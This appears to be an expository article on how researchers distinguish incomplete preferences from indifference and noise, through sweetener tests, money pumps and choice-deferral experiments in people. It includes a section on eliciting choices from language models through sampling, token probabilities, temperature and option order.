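# Measuring incomplete preferences and indecision in humans and language models

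## What incomplete preferences are, and why one choice cannot reveal them

In economics and decision theory, an agent's preferences are its ranking of the options it might face. The standard theory assumes completeness, which means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them, ranking them as exactly equal. An agent has incomplete preferences if, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. For example, someone deciding between a well-paid job and a job with a lot of free time may be unable to say which is better for her, yet think it plainly wrong that the two are exactly as good as each other.

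Economists and psychologists have looked for such gaps by experiment, first in people and lately in large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. The gaps are hard to measure because most experiments use a forced choice, a task in which the subject must pick exactly one option, and someone with a gap in her ranking can still pick one.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave modern utility theory its axioms in the 1940s, conceded that a person may not always be able to decide which of two alternatives he prefers. They thought a theory without the completeness axiom was possible but complicated, and did not develop one. Aumann (1962) did, in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. He called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, inaccurate as a description of people and hard to accept even as a standard of rationality (quoted in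 Lederman 2023, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*).

### Four ways two options can stand to each other

The definitions are easiest to state from a single relation, weak preference. Write x ≿ y for "x is at least as good as y" in the agent's ranking. Lederman derives the other relations from it:

- strict preference, x ≻ y: x ≿ y holds and y ≿ x does not;
- indifference, x ~ y: both x ≿ y and y ≿ x hold;
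- incomparability, x ⋈ y: neither holds.

Strict preference in the other direction, y ≻ x, is the fourth case, and every pair falls into exactly one of the four. Completeness is the claim that for all x and y, at least one of x ≿ y and y ≿ x holds, so no pair is incomparable. Transitivity is the separate claim that if x ≿ y and y ≿ z, then x ≿ z. Most theories of incomplete preferences keep transitivity.

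In both indifference and incomparability, neither option is strictly preferred, but only indifferent options must share a position in the ranking. *The Myth of the Indifference Curve* (Mandler, 2025) defines two options as indifferent when they have the same set of better options and the same set of worse ones. Incomparable options can differ in these sets, which is why a small improvement to one option breaks a tie between indifferent options but may leave incomparable options incomparable.

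### Two jobs, many weights

Suppose that two jobs have scores out of 100 for pay and for free time. Job A is (60, 40) and job B is (40, 60). A person who gives pay a weight w, and free time the rest, values a job at

w × pay + (1 − w) × free time.

If she had settled on one weight, she could rank any two jobs. But suppose every weight from 0.3 to 0.7 seems reasonable to her, and she ranks one job above another only if it scores higher at every one of those weights. At w = 0.3, A scores 46 and B scores 54. At w = 0.7 the scores swap, so she leaves A and B unranked.

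She can still rank some jobs. She prefers a job at (70, 38) to A, despite the lost free time, because it scores higher at every weight in her range. In general, she will give up a point of free time for at least 2⅓ points of pay, and a point of pay for at least 2⅓ points of free time. She has no ranking when the trade-off falls between those two rates. Mandler (2025), in *Marginal Utility Matters*, describes such agents as having a band of trade-offs where the textbook consumer has a single one. He suggests that the band can arise when a person finds several rankings reasonable and commits herself only where they all agree.

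The same idea works in general. Let p and q be lotteries, that is, probability distributions over prizes, and let U be a set of utility functions, each of which gives every prize a number. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, studied preferences of the form

p ≿ q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

where E_p[u] is the average utility of the prizes in p, weighted by their probabilities. If two functions in U put p and q in opposite orders, the pair is unranked. If U contains a single function, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. They proved that, under a technical condition on the set of prizes, a transitive preference has this form exactly when it satisfies two further axioms. Independence requires that if p ≿ q, mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion preserves the ranking. Continuity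 requires that a ranking which holds all along two converging sequences of lotteries also holds at their limits. These are essentially von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms with completeness taken out.

Economists often credit the formula to Aumann, as *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) does, but his own result was weaker, as Dubra and colleagues point out. He looked for one utility function that respects every ranking the agent has: if p ≻ q then E_p[u] > E_q[u], and if p ~ q then the two are equal. The converse need not hold, so the function doesn't show which options the agent leaves unranked. In the example of the two jobs, the weight 0.5 gives a function of this kind, since any job that wins at all weights from 0.3 to 0.7 also wins at 0.5. Yet it gives A and B 50 points each, as if they were tied. The weight 0.6 also works, but it gives A 52 points and B 48,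 as if she preferred A. A researcher who fits one utility function to somebody's choices will get a complete ranking whether or not the person has one.

### Imprecise tastes and imprecise beliefs

Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, a paper that had circulated since 1986, put the gap somewhere else, in the agent's probabilities. His options are gambles whose payoffs depend on uncertain events, and his agent has a set Π of probability distributions over those events:

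x ≻ y if and only if E_π[x] > E_π[y] for every π in Π.

The ranking is complete only if Π contains a single distribution. Suppose gamble A pays 60 if it rains and 40 if it stays dry, gamble B pays the reverse, and the agent considers any probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.7 reasonable. She cannot rank the gambles, by the same arithmetic as in the jobs example.

Nielsen and Rigotti call having many utility functions "imprecise tastes" and having many probability distributions "imprecise beliefs"; *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) calls them indecisiveness in tastes and in beliefs. Nielsen and Rigotti's example is a person who cannot decide between two insurance policies. She may be unsure how likely she is to fall ill, or how much risk she is willing to bear. Better information about illness could help her decide if her beliefs are imprecise, but not if only her tastes are.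 If both are imprecise, she prefers one policy only when it is better under every combination of her utility functions and probability distributions. The woman with the two job offers has only imprecise tastes, because she knows exactly what each job pays and how much time it leaves her.

Exact indifference is rare in both models. Two jobs tie in her ranking only if they tie at every weight from 0.3 to 0.7, which requires identical scores. In *On the indifference relation in Bewley preferences*, Gerasimou proved a corresponding result for Bewley's gambles. With two possible events, preferences are incomplete if and only if indifference is trivial.

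Mandler imagines a couple choosing a film, each of whom claims to be indifferent and asks the other to decide. Under textbook preferences, exact ties make up a tiny share of all possible pairs, so such claims should be rare, but they are common. Mandler concludes that the couple cannot rank the films. The argument has some force, but it is strongest for finely graded options such as bundles of goods, and someone who is not indifferent may still be able to rank the films. One of the two may be polite, or too tired to think about it. An observer sees only indecision, the state of not settling on an option, which can have causes other than gaps in a ranking.

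### What a single pick leaves open

Suppose an experimenter makes the woman choose between A and B, and she picks A. At least four different states are consistent with her choice.

| Her state | Weight on pay | Scores of A and B | Why she picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for A | 0.6 | 52 and 48 | A is better for her |
| Indifference | exactly 0.5 | 50 and 50 | she has to pick something |
| Incompleteness | anything from 0.3 to 0.7 | from 46 and 54 to 54 and 46 | she has to pick something |
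| Complete ranking with noise | 0.45 | 49 and 51 | a slip or a passing mood outweighs B's small lead |

In the bottom row she ranks B above A, so an experimenter who assumes that her pick shows her preference will wrongly conclude that she prefers A. Economists call this kind of model, which adds random noise to one complete ranking, a random utility model.

Repeating the question is of limited help. Someone with a strong preference for A should choose it nearly every time, but so will someone who habitually takes the first option, if A is listed first. A person who is indifferent or has a preference gap may well have that habit. A mixture of As and Bs fits the other three rows about equally well. Amos Tversky reported in 1969 that people who face the same pair repeatedly often vary their choice, which he attributed to inherent variability or "momentary fluctuation in the evaluative process".

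In *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, Cailloux and Destercke (2017) argue that people's choices shift systematically as well as fluctuating. They give this as a reason not to model everybody as having a complete ranking plus fluctuation, though they admit that one could. In one of the experiments they cite, Tversky and colleagues described two programmes for a polluted beach, a full clean-up at $750,000 a year and a partial one at $250,000. Of 104 people who chose directly, 48% took the full clean-up. Another 170 people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally good, and only 12% of them gave answers implying that they preferred the full clean-up. If people had one stable ranking plus noise, changing the question should not shift the share so far in one direction.

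That is good evidence against the simplest noise model. It is weaker evidence for incompleteness, because a person might have a different but definite ranking under each way of asking. Under Cailloux and Destercke's definition, that person's preferences would still be incomplete, because they count a preference only if the person's attraction to an option stays the same over a reasonable time and across irrelevant changes of context. This definition makes completeness testable, and completeness fails the test. But noise also makes it fail, so an experimenter who wants to distinguish a missing preference from a noisy ranking needs a different definition.

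### Preference in the mind and preference in the choice

Whether a gap in preferences can show up in behaviour depends on what a preference is. On one view, it is a mental state, a judgement that one option serves the agent better (psychological preference). On another, it is simply what the agent chooses (revealed preference). Lederman, citing earlier work by Mandler on this contrast, notes that it is natural to treat psychological preference as incomplete, but not revealed preference. Paul Samuelson proposed the choice-based view in 1938 to rid economics of mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his proposal was highly influential at the time, but economists have largely not followed it. Psychologists have recently argued for the other view. *Choices without preferences* (2025) rejects completeness as psychologically implausible and derives well-known oddities,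 such as people's attachment to the status quo, from rational choice without it.

If preference is defined as choice, forcing a choice from every pair yields a complete relation by construction. Nishimura and Ok (2018) accept this but note that the relation may not be transitive. Bewley rejects this definition, but gives a short argument that it leaves no room for incomparability. Someone who has chosen x over y will either accept a small bribe to switch or refuse it. If refusal counts as preference and acceptance as indifference, no behaviour is left for incomparability to explain.

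The argument seems right for isolated choices. Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, grants that one-shot choices cannot distinguish indifference from incompleteness in behaviour, but finds that sequences of trades can. Suppose the woman swaps job A for B, which she cannot rank against A, and then swaps B for a job at (59, 39), which she cannot rank against B. Neither swap went against her preferences, yet she ends up with a job that is worse than A on both counts. Swaps between options she is indifferent between can never lead her to an inferior outcome.

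But she may see the danger and refuse the first swap. Bewley expects this because his theory assumes inertia, meaning that an agent leaves the status quo only for something it prefers. He says the theory's testable predictions come largely from this assumption. So incompleteness can have observable consequences, but to find them an experimenter needs either several linked choices or a free choice, in which the subject may defer, abstain or report that she has no ranking.

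### How a language model is made to choose

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To get a choice from it, a researcher writes a prompt that describes the two jobs, labels them and asks for one label. People disagree about whether a model has anything like a preference in the mental sense. The definitions above need only a relation over options, so the researcher can ask which relation fits the model's outputs without settling that dispute.

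Researchers commonly record the choice in one of two ways. They send the same prompt many times and count the answers, or they read off the probabilities of the two label tokens, if the developer gives access to them. Reading off the probabilities takes less compute, but some of the probability usually lies on other tokens, such as the opening words of a refusal. Rescaling the probabilities of the two labels to add up to 100% turns the task into a forced choice after the fact and discards the part of the output where indecision might have appeared. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the probability of the label depends on that reasoning, so researchers have to sample whole answers.

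How much repeated answers vary depends partly on a setting called temperature. The model gives each token a raw score z, and the sampling program picks tokens with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. If a model picks job A 60% of the time and job B 40% of the time at T = 1, the same scores produce A about 69% of the time at T = 0.5, and A's share approaches 100% as T approaches zero. Researchers therefore can't infer a strong preference from perfect consistency at a low temperature, or deliberate randomizing from variation at a higher one. They often fit these frequencies with a random utility model, which assumes a complete ranking.

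The order of the options matters too, because models can favour a position or a label regardless of what it stands for. Researchers usually correct for this by asking in both orders and averaging the results. Suppose one model picks whichever job comes first 80% of the time, so A gets 80% in one order and 20% in the other, while a second model splits evenly in each order. Both average 50% for A. Reporting the two orders separately would reveal the first model's position bias, but the second model's even split would still be consistent with indifference, an unranked pair, or a complete ranking with heavy noise.

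## Small improvements as a test of indifference

The usual way to tell indifference from a gap in someone's ranking is to improve one of the two options slightly. Economists and philosophers call the improvement a sweetener, and A+ is job A with a sweetener. If the woman with the two job offers was indifferent between A and B, she should prefer A+ to B, so if she still has no preference between A+ and B, she was not indifferent.

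### The argument step by step

Suppose that she is indifferent between the plain jobs, A ~ B, and prefers the sweetened job to the plain one, A+ ≻ A.

1. Since A+ ≿ A and A ≿ B, transitivity gives A+ ≿ B.
2. If B ≿ A+ held too, then A ≿ B and transitivity would give A ≿ A+, which contradicts A+ ≻ A. So B ≿ A+ is false.
3. Steps 1 and 2 together mean that A+ ≻ B.

So anyone who prefers A+ to A but doesn't prefer A+ to B is not indifferent between A and B. If she also prefers neither A to B nor B to A, the pair is unranked.

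Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Ronald de Sousa illustrated it in 1974 with the example of a married woman who hesitates when a would-be lover offers her $1,000 for a weekend away. If she were indifferent between accepting and refusing, she would accept when the offer rose to $1,500, because she prefers $1,500 to $1,000, but she still hesitates. Joseph Raz (1986), who compared careers in law and music, called the pattern a failure of transitivity and used it as his test of incommensurability. In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) developed her 1997 discussion into an argument for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

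Raz's phrase is a little misleading, because ≿ is still transitive. The principle that fails is negative transitivity, which says that if she does not prefer A+ to B, and does not prefer B to A, then she does not prefer A+ to A. A transitive ranking can violate this principle only if it has gaps. Messerli and Reuter (2016) explain in *Hard cases of comparison* that they mean negative transitivity when they report that people "violate transitivity".

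The argument does need ordinary transitivity, though. Reuter and Messerli (2017), in *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, claim that first-order logic is enough, because if A equals B, one can replace B with A in any comparison. That is valid if A and B are identical, but two equally good jobs are not identical, so swapping them in a comparison already assumes transitivity.

A more practical weakness is that the experimenter must already know that the subject does not prefer B to A. Suppose she has a complete ranking with a weight of 0.45 on pay, so that A scores 49 and B scores 51. A sweetener worth one point raises A+ only to 50, so she still prefers B. The experimenter can fix this by sweetening each job in turn. Someone with a complete ranking either finds A at least as good as B, and so prefers A+ to B, or finds B at least as good as A, and so prefers B+ to A. If she prefers neither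 sweetened job to the other plain one, her ranking is incomplete.

### How large a sweetener she needs

The woman in the earlier example finds every weight on pay from 0.3 to 0.7 reasonable. Job A scores (60, 40) and job B scores (40, 60), with pay listed first. Adding 2 points to both of A's scores gives an improved job, A+, at (62, 42). A+ beats A at every weight, but it doesn't settle her choice, because it scores 48 against B's 54 at a weight of 0.3 and 56 against 46 at 0.7. Adding 8 points instead gives (68, 48), which ties with B at 0.3 and wins at every other weight in her range, so any improvement above 8 points puts A+ ahead throughout. If she used only a weight of 0.5, A and B would tie at 50, and any improvement to A would put it ahead.

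The required sweetener therefore measures the gap, but sweetening only one job finds only one end of it. If her weights ran from 0.45 to 0.7, A would need just over 2 points and B just over 8. The two sweeteners add up to 10 points for that range of 0.25 and 16 points for the original range of 0.4, or 40 points per unit of weight in both cases. Researchers later looked for a similar band in the range of prices over which people randomize, and have since tried sweeteners on language models.

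The size of the sweetener needed to produce a preference depends on the stakes as well as the range of weights. Pruss (2024) imagines a tyrant who offers a choice between saving ten lives plus a small chance of a slice of cake, and saving the same ten lives plus an equally small chance of a beautiful song. If cake and song are unranked, so are the two offers, however small the chance. Likewise, a 1% chance of job A and a 1% chance of job B are unranked for her, but adding a guaranteed bonus of just over 0.08 points to one would make her prefer it. An experimenter who always adds a dollar may therefore miss gaps in preferences over minor options, and needing a smaller sweetener doesn't show that someone's tastes are more precise.

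Caspar Hare's *Take the Sugar* (2010) raises a puzzle that can be adapted to the jobs. A coin toss decides which of two sealed envelopes holds A and which holds B, and the job in the left envelope then gets 2 extra points on both scores. She faces either A+ and B or B+ and A, and in both cases she has no preference between the contents. Yet whatever weights she gives the two scores, the left envelope is worth 52 points on average and the right one 50. Hare argues that she should take the left. Lederman discusses a principle from Manzini and Mariotti that would leave the envelopes unranked, and he counts this against the principle. The envelopes would be a useful control in an experiment, because someone who takes the left one has noticed the extra points and values them. If she has no preference between A+ and B, inattention is then an unlikely reason.

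### Telling the two apart from choices

*Indifference or indecisiveness?* (Eliaz and Ok, 2006) applies the same idea to choices from menus. Under the standard axiom, the weak axiom of revealed preference, if someone is willing to take A when B is available, and willing to take B from another menu that contains A, she must be willing to take A from that menu too. The woman with the gap violates this axiom. She might take either job from {A, B}, but from {A, A+, B} she might take A+ or B and never A, because A+ is better than A. Eliaz and Ok's weaker axiom requires her to be willing to take A from a menu only if, for each job she would take from that menu, there is some menu containing that job from which she would take A. Her choices satisfy this axiom because she would take A+ from {A, A+, B} and never takes A when A+ is available.

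Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, base this test on a definition of indifference that Mandler also uses. Under this definition, a person is indifferent between two options if the same options are better than each and the same options are worse than each. In the example, she is not indifferent between A and B, because she prefers A+ to A but not to B.

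To apply the test, an experimenter must know every option a person would be willing to choose, but a single choice reveals only one. Ok and Tserenjigmid use repeated choices and count an option as acceptable if the person chooses it with any probability above zero. They admit that this rule is crude. If someone chooses x over y 99% of the time, the rule treats neither as strictly better, although the occasional y is more plausibly a mistake. They also prove that a standard random utility model always fits their definition of choice from incomplete preferences, so passing the test does not rule out a noisy but complete ranking.

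### Improvements too small to notice

People often fail to notice small differences. In 1956, R. Duncan Luce modeled this with what he called semiorders, in which a person has one utility function U and a threshold δ, and prefers x to y only if U(x) − U(y) > δ. In Luce's illustration, nobody can taste the difference between a cup of coffee and one with a speck more sugar, although enough specks add up to a cup that tastes different.

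A threshold can produce the small-improvement pattern, but only if A and B differ in utility. If their utilities are equal, any sweetener that makes A+ noticeably better than A also makes it noticeably better than B. But suppose A is worth 50 and B is worth 51 to someone with a threshold of 3. A sweetener of 3.5 makes A+ worth 53.5. She prefers A+ to A, but has no preference between A and B or between A+ and B. Her answers match those of somebody with conflicting weights, although she has only one utility function.

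Sweetening both jobs exposes the difference. B+ is worth 54.5, so she prefers it to A. If the threshold is fixed and each sweetener is noticeable on its own, she must prefer at least one sweetened job to the other plain job. When A's utility is no higher than B's, B+ beats A by more than the threshold, because it beats B by more than the threshold. When B's utility is lower, A+ beats B for the same reason. So if she prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, but neither A+ to B nor B+ to A, no fixed threshold can explain her answers.

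The objection still holds if the threshold grows with the difference between the options. An extra day of holiday is easy to notice between two otherwise identical jobs but might go unnoticed between a job in law and a job in art. Such a variable threshold is hard to distinguish from a gap in preferences.

### Ignorance, vagueness and parity

Perhaps the woman has an exact weight but does not know what it is. Messerli and Reuter reply that if people can't choose merely because two options are too close in value, a sweetener should let them choose. This reply works only if she is slightly unsure of her weight. If she knows only that it lies between 0.3 and 0.7, a 2-point sweetener helps her no more than it helps someone with a real preference gap. Ignorance about the options themselves is easier to address, because an experimenter can use familiar ones.

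John Broome has argued that what looks like incomparability is really vagueness. "Better" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, and then it's indeterminate whether A is better than B. In the jobs example, each weight from 0.3 to 0.7 would be an acceptable way to make "better" precise. At each weight, one job is better or the two tie, so it is true that one of the three standard relations holds, but indeterminate which one. If she has a gap instead, none of them holds. Nicolas Espinoza, in *The small improvement argument* (2008), contends that the argument cannot distinguish vagueness from a gap.

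Broome's case rests on what he calls the collapsing principle. If it is false that B is better than A+, but not false that A+ is better than B, then it is true that A+ is better. If there were a real gap, then as the sweetener gradually increased, there should be a blurry stretch near 8 points where B is definitely not better and it's unclear whether A+ is. But under the principle, A+ is better in every such case, so the gap would need a perfectly sharp edge. Broome thinks that implausible and concludes that there is only vagueness. Critics have offered counterexamples to the principle. It's hard to see how the woman's choices would differ depending on who is right.

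Chang accepts that none of the three standard relations holds in such cases, but she says the options are on a par rather than incomparable. She also argues that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. A terrible painter is plainly worse than Mozart, and we can imagine him improving in tiny steps until he matches Michelangelo. If no tiny step can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. *Parity and comparability* objects that the premise about tiny steps may beg the question. Martijn Boot, in *Parity, Incomparability and Rationally Justified Choice* (2009), thinks the small-improvement argument supports incomparability instead.

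Part of the dispute is about terminology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reserves "incomparable" for pairs with no positive relation between them, and parity is a positive relation. Under the definitions used in the example of the two jobs, a pair is unranked whenever neither option is at least as good as the other, which includes options on a par. Parity is therefore a theory of what unranked pairs are like, and it does not undermine the test of indifference.

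### What people answer

Messerli and Reuter tested the argument on workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They asked 99 people whether a successful career as a lawyer was better than, worse than, or neither better nor worse than one as an artist, and 42 answered "neither". When the law career came with two extra days of holiday, 33 of the 42 still answered "neither". For comparison, another 97 people considered two equally appealing law firms. Almost all of them answered "neither" at first, but only 9 still did when one firm offered the extra days.

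In Messerli and Reuter's 2017 experiments, participants named two drinks, events, courses of study or countries that they could not rank. The results showed a large difference, which resembles what the argument predicts. The inference also requires that people prefer an option with the sweetener to the same option without it. Messerli and Reuter tested this too, and repeated the experiment with a choice between an evening of sports and an evening with friends, using one dollar as the sweetener.

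| Choice | Sweetener | Still "neither" with the sweetener | Of those, prefer A+ to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer or artist | two days of holiday | 33 of 42 | 20 of 33 |
| Friends or sports | $1 | 60% | 71% |
| Two drinks | 5% discount | 38% | 6 of 21 |
| Two events | 5% discount | 37% | 3 of 14 |
| Two courses of study | 5% discount | 51% | 17 of 29 |
| Two countries, for 1 year | $1 a week | 39 of 83 | 13 of 39 |
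| Two countries, for 25 years | $1 a week | 42 of 78 | 22 of 42 |

Multiplying the last two columns gives the share of initially undecided people who showed the whole pattern, which ranges from about 8% for events to 48% for careers. The rest either came to prefer the sweetened option or said the sweetener was no improvement, and in the second case the test shows nothing about them. The friends-or-sports result answers the objection that people don't know what the options are like, since most people know what an evening with friends is like.

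Reuter and Messerli conclude that people show the pattern mainly when the decision is important, but the evidence for this is thin. The difference in results between 1 year and 25 years abroad was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.084). The total value of the sweetener also differed, because a dollar a week comes to $52 over one year and $1,300 over 25.

As a control, Reuter and Messerli asked another 103 people only the last question, whether a discounted drink, event or course was better than the same one at full price. Between 85% and 91% said it was, compared with 21% to 59% of those who had already answered "neither" about the discounted option and its rival. Some of those who had answered "neither" probably just repeated that answer. If so, some of the "neither" answers to the second question may be repetitions too, in which case the column of people who still answered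 "neither" after the discount overstates how many had a gap.

In another study, Messerli and Reuter asked how large the sweetener would have to be. Of 155 people, 71 had no preference between careers in law and architecture. Those asked about law wanted an average of 11.4 extra days of holiday before they would choose it, and those asked about architecture wanted 7.0. If they had been indifferent, one day should have been enough. But asking how many days a firm "would need to offer" encourages people to name a large number.

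The same participants also rated how much holidays mattered to them. Messerli and Reuter reasoned that if the careers were strictly incomparable, people would decide on the holidays alone, so those who cared most about holidays would need the fewest days. They found almost no correlation (r = −0.07) and took this to favour rough comparability, the family of views that includes parity. But whichever view is right, someone who values each day more should need fewer days to make up for any given gap, so the lack of correlation may only mean that the answers were noisy.

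Philosophers have also suggested a quicker test: Peter Schaber and Chang both hold that tossing a coin is appropriate when options are equally good, but not in hard cases. In Reuter and Messerli's three scenarios, about drinks, events and courses, 37 of the 64 people whom the discount did not sway thought a coin toss appropriate, as did 53 of the 82 whom it did. No scenario showed a significant difference between the two groups, so willingness to toss a coin is poor evidence of indifference.

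All these choices were hypothetical, and Reuter and Messerli concede that only real choices could settle what people do.

### Trading down from A+ to A

The small-improvement pattern also seems to make people exploitable. As in the earlier job swaps, the woman can swap A+ for B and then B for A without acting against a preference, and end up worse off. She would pay a little to get A+ back, and then the cycle can start over. Decision theorists call this a money pump, and some conclude that incomplete preferences are irrational.

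According to Mandler, two options have the same better options and the same worse options exactly when swapping one for the other can never turn a harmless series of trades into a harmful one. If an agent trades A+ for B, she can then trade B for A and end up with something worse than A+, so she is not indifferent between A+ and B.

Reuter and Messerli cite Martin Peterson's proposal that an agent can escape the pump by deciding at random. That seems too hopeful, since someone who tosses a fair coin at each of the two swaps still ends up with A a quarter of the time. A better defence is never to take an option worse than one already turned down. When the woman swaps A+ for B, she turns down A+. A is worse than A+, so she refuses the second swap and keeps B, which is not worse than what she had at the start. She doesn't need a complete ranking to follow this rule, but she must remember what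 she has turned down, and her choices now depend on her past as well as on the available options.

Someone who refuses to swap B for A may prefer B or may be following the rule, so avoiding the money pump is not evidence of a complete ranking. In a safer test, the experimenter lets her choose between A and B and, if she takes A, offers to swap it for B. If she accepts, she has apparently shown no strict preference either way. The experimenter then offers her A+, an improved version of A, in exchange for B. The rule permits this trade, and an indifferent person would accept it. If she declines, she may have a gap in her preferences, or she may have become attached to B.

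## Experiments in which people may defer the choice

An experimenter can let people put off choosing, instead of sweetening one of their options. If the woman with the two job offers asks both employers for another week, she may be unable to rank the jobs, but she may also be hoping for a third offer or be too busy to think about it today. Researchers try to separate these explanations by varying the available options and the penalty for waiting.

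### One bargain or two

The best-known experiments are by the psychologists Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *Choice under Conflict*. They asked people to imagine that they were considering buying a CD player and passed a shop with a one-day clearance sale. Three groups saw different offers. *Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) gives the results.

| Players on offer | Buy the Sony | Buy the Aiwa | Wait |
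|---|---|---|---|
| Sony at $99, well below list price | 66% | not offered | 34% |
| The same Sony, and a top-of-the-line Aiwa at $169, also well below list price | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| The same Sony, and an inferior Aiwa at its list price of $105 | 73% | 3% | 24% |

Ordinary utility maximization treats waiting as one more option. Suppose waiting is worth 50 to someone and the Sony is worth 55, so she buys the Sony when it is the only player on sale. If the better Aiwa is also on sale, she may buy it instead, but she won't wait, because the Sony is still worth more to her than waiting. Adding the Aiwa can therefore turn people who would have waited into buyers, but not the reverse. The share who wait should not rise, but it rose from 34% to 46%.

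A random utility model doesn't explain this result. Whatever values the noise produces, waiting can be the best of the three options only if it is also better than the Sony. More generally, adding an option cannot increase the share of people who choose an existing one, a principle called regularity.

Incomplete preferences don't explain the result by themselves either. Someone who prefers each player to waiting, but can't rank the players, would do better to buy either one than to wait. A theory that predicts she waits needs an extra rule, such as that she buys only when one option is at least as good as all the others. Shafir and colleagues suggest that people look for a reason to choose, and that the inferior Aiwa gives them a reason to buy the Sony, while the better Aiwa gives them a reason against it.

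In *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*, Redelmeier and Shafir (1995) found a similar pattern among doctors. They sent 287 family physicians in Ontario a description of a patient with osteoarthritis. When there was one medication to consider, 72% prescribed it, but when there were two, only 53% prescribed either. They found similar discrepancies among neurologists and neurosurgeons deciding about carotid artery surgery, and among 41 legislators deciding about hospital closures.

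### Waiting in order to search or learn

In the CD problem, the third option was to wait "until you learn more about the various models". A shopper who sees two bargains in one shop may infer that good deals are common, which makes waiting more valuable. If so, a utility maximizer might wait after seeing the second offer, and the argument from regularity fails.

Tversky and Shafir tried to exclude this explanation by showing people all 12 possible options in advance. In one version, people could choose between a 65% chance of $15 and a 30% chance of $35, or pay $1 to add a random gamble from the list. For others, the second gamble was a 65% chance of $14, plainly worse than the first. Across these gambles and a parallel problem about student apartments, people asked for another option 64% of the time when the choice involved a conflict and 40% of the time when one option was plainly worse.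 A utility maximizer should not ask more often when there is a conflict, because the best option from the other condition is still available.

They also ran an experiment in which waiting was impossible. Students who had earned $1.50 could swap it for a metal pen, and 75% did. When other students could swap it for either the metal pen or a pair of plastic pens, 47% gave up the money. Students could not learn more about the pens by keeping the money. However, only 80 students took part, and they may have been attached to the money they already had, which could have affected their choices.

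*Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option* (Dhar, 1997) reports a larger test with 300 students, who all first saw the same five products in each category. Of those then offered a single laptop, 32% chose to keep looking, compared with 46% to 48% of those also offered a comparable laptop and 12% of those also offered an inferior one. Across four kinds of product, adding an equally attractive second option raised deferral by 12 percentage points. In another study, whether the two options differed on two features or four made no significant difference to deferral.

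Dhar attributes deferral to uncertainty about which option is better when they are close in attractiveness. This uncertainty need not mean that preferences are incomplete, since a person can have a complete ranking and be unsure what it is. In a further study, students first stated how many dollars each feature was worth to them, and deferral between two attractive products fell by 15 points. When one product was clearly better, the same exercise reduced deferral by only 3 points, which was not significant. The exercise may have helped students discover a trade-off they already had or settle on one for the first time.

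The basic effect may not be robust. Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2023), in *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, reanalysed published data and ran 40 direct and conceptual replications with 26,703 participants in total. They concluded that the results cast doubt on whether the earlier findings replicate. Simonson also co-wrote *Reason-based choice*. The table of CD players therefore illustrates well what would count against utility maximization, but it is weak evidence that people generally behave this way.

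A recent trial with doctors also found the opposite effect. Medical Economics (2025) reports that 402 American primary care physicians were more likely to choose an evidence-based alternative when a prompt in the patient's electronic record offered two or more than when it offered one. Collins's *More options, more action* presents this result as contradicting Redelmeier and Shafir. The setting differed in that the prompts offered only appropriate alternatives, but regularity predicts an effect in this direction.

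### Paying to postpone

If deferring is free, someone who defers may simply be indifferent between the options. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, therefore put a small price on deferral. Each problem involved a lottery p and a sure amount of money q. Subjects could commit at once to p* or q*, versions with slightly larger prizes, or keep p and q open and choose between them a week later. Danan and Ziegelmeyer counted p and q as unranked if the subject chose to keep both open rather than commit to p*, and also rather than commit to q*.

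Suppose she is indifferent between a lottery and $10, and the bonus is 50 cents. Committing to $10.50 is better for her than anything she could get by waiting. More generally, if her ranking is complete and stable, she should be willing to commit to p* or to q*, just as she would prefer at least one sweetened job to the plain version of the other.

Danan and Ziegelmeyer report that preferences were "significantly incomplete", while risk aversion was broadly unaffected. But the argument assumes that a participant's ranking of p and q won't change during the week. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that next week p will be worth 12 to her and q 8, or the reverse. With a bonus worth 1, committing to either now gives her 11 on average. Waiting gives her 12, because she can choose once she knows which she prefers. She would therefore give up the bonus to wait, even if her ranking was complete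 at every moment. Economists call this a preference for flexibility. The smaller the bonus, the less her tastes need to shift to make waiting worthwhile.

People may also pay to defer when they gain no flexibility. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* reports seven experiments in which people deferred important decisions more often than unimportant ones, even when deferral cost money and had no material benefit. The effect did not depend on conflict between the options and disappeared only when one option was clearly dominant. Paying to defer therefore rules out indifference in someone who weighs the costs, but people who see delay as the proper way to treat a serious decision may also pay to defer.

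Feldman and Zhou (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice*, registered a design that could also measure the size of a gap in a subject's preferences. Subjects would work through lists of choices between lotteries and could defer some of them. The deferred choices would show the range over which a subject was undecided.

### Three causes of deferral

In *Indecisiveness, undesirability and overload revealed through rational choice deferral* (2018), Gerasimou models three reasons for not choosing. An indecisive person has incomplete preferences and chooses only if some option is at least as good as every other on the menu (the dominant-choice model). A person who finds the options undesirable has a complete ranking but defers unless the best option reaches some minimum standard. An overloaded person also has a complete ranking but defers when the menu is too complex. In all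 three models, a person who chooses takes the best available option, so her choices never contradict each other.

The models differ in how changes to the menu affect deferral. Suppose job A is at (60, 40), job B is at (40, 60), a worse version of A is at (55, 35), and job C, at (65, 65), is better than the others in both pay and free time. In this example, only C meets the second person's standard, and the third person can handle a menu of two jobs but not three.

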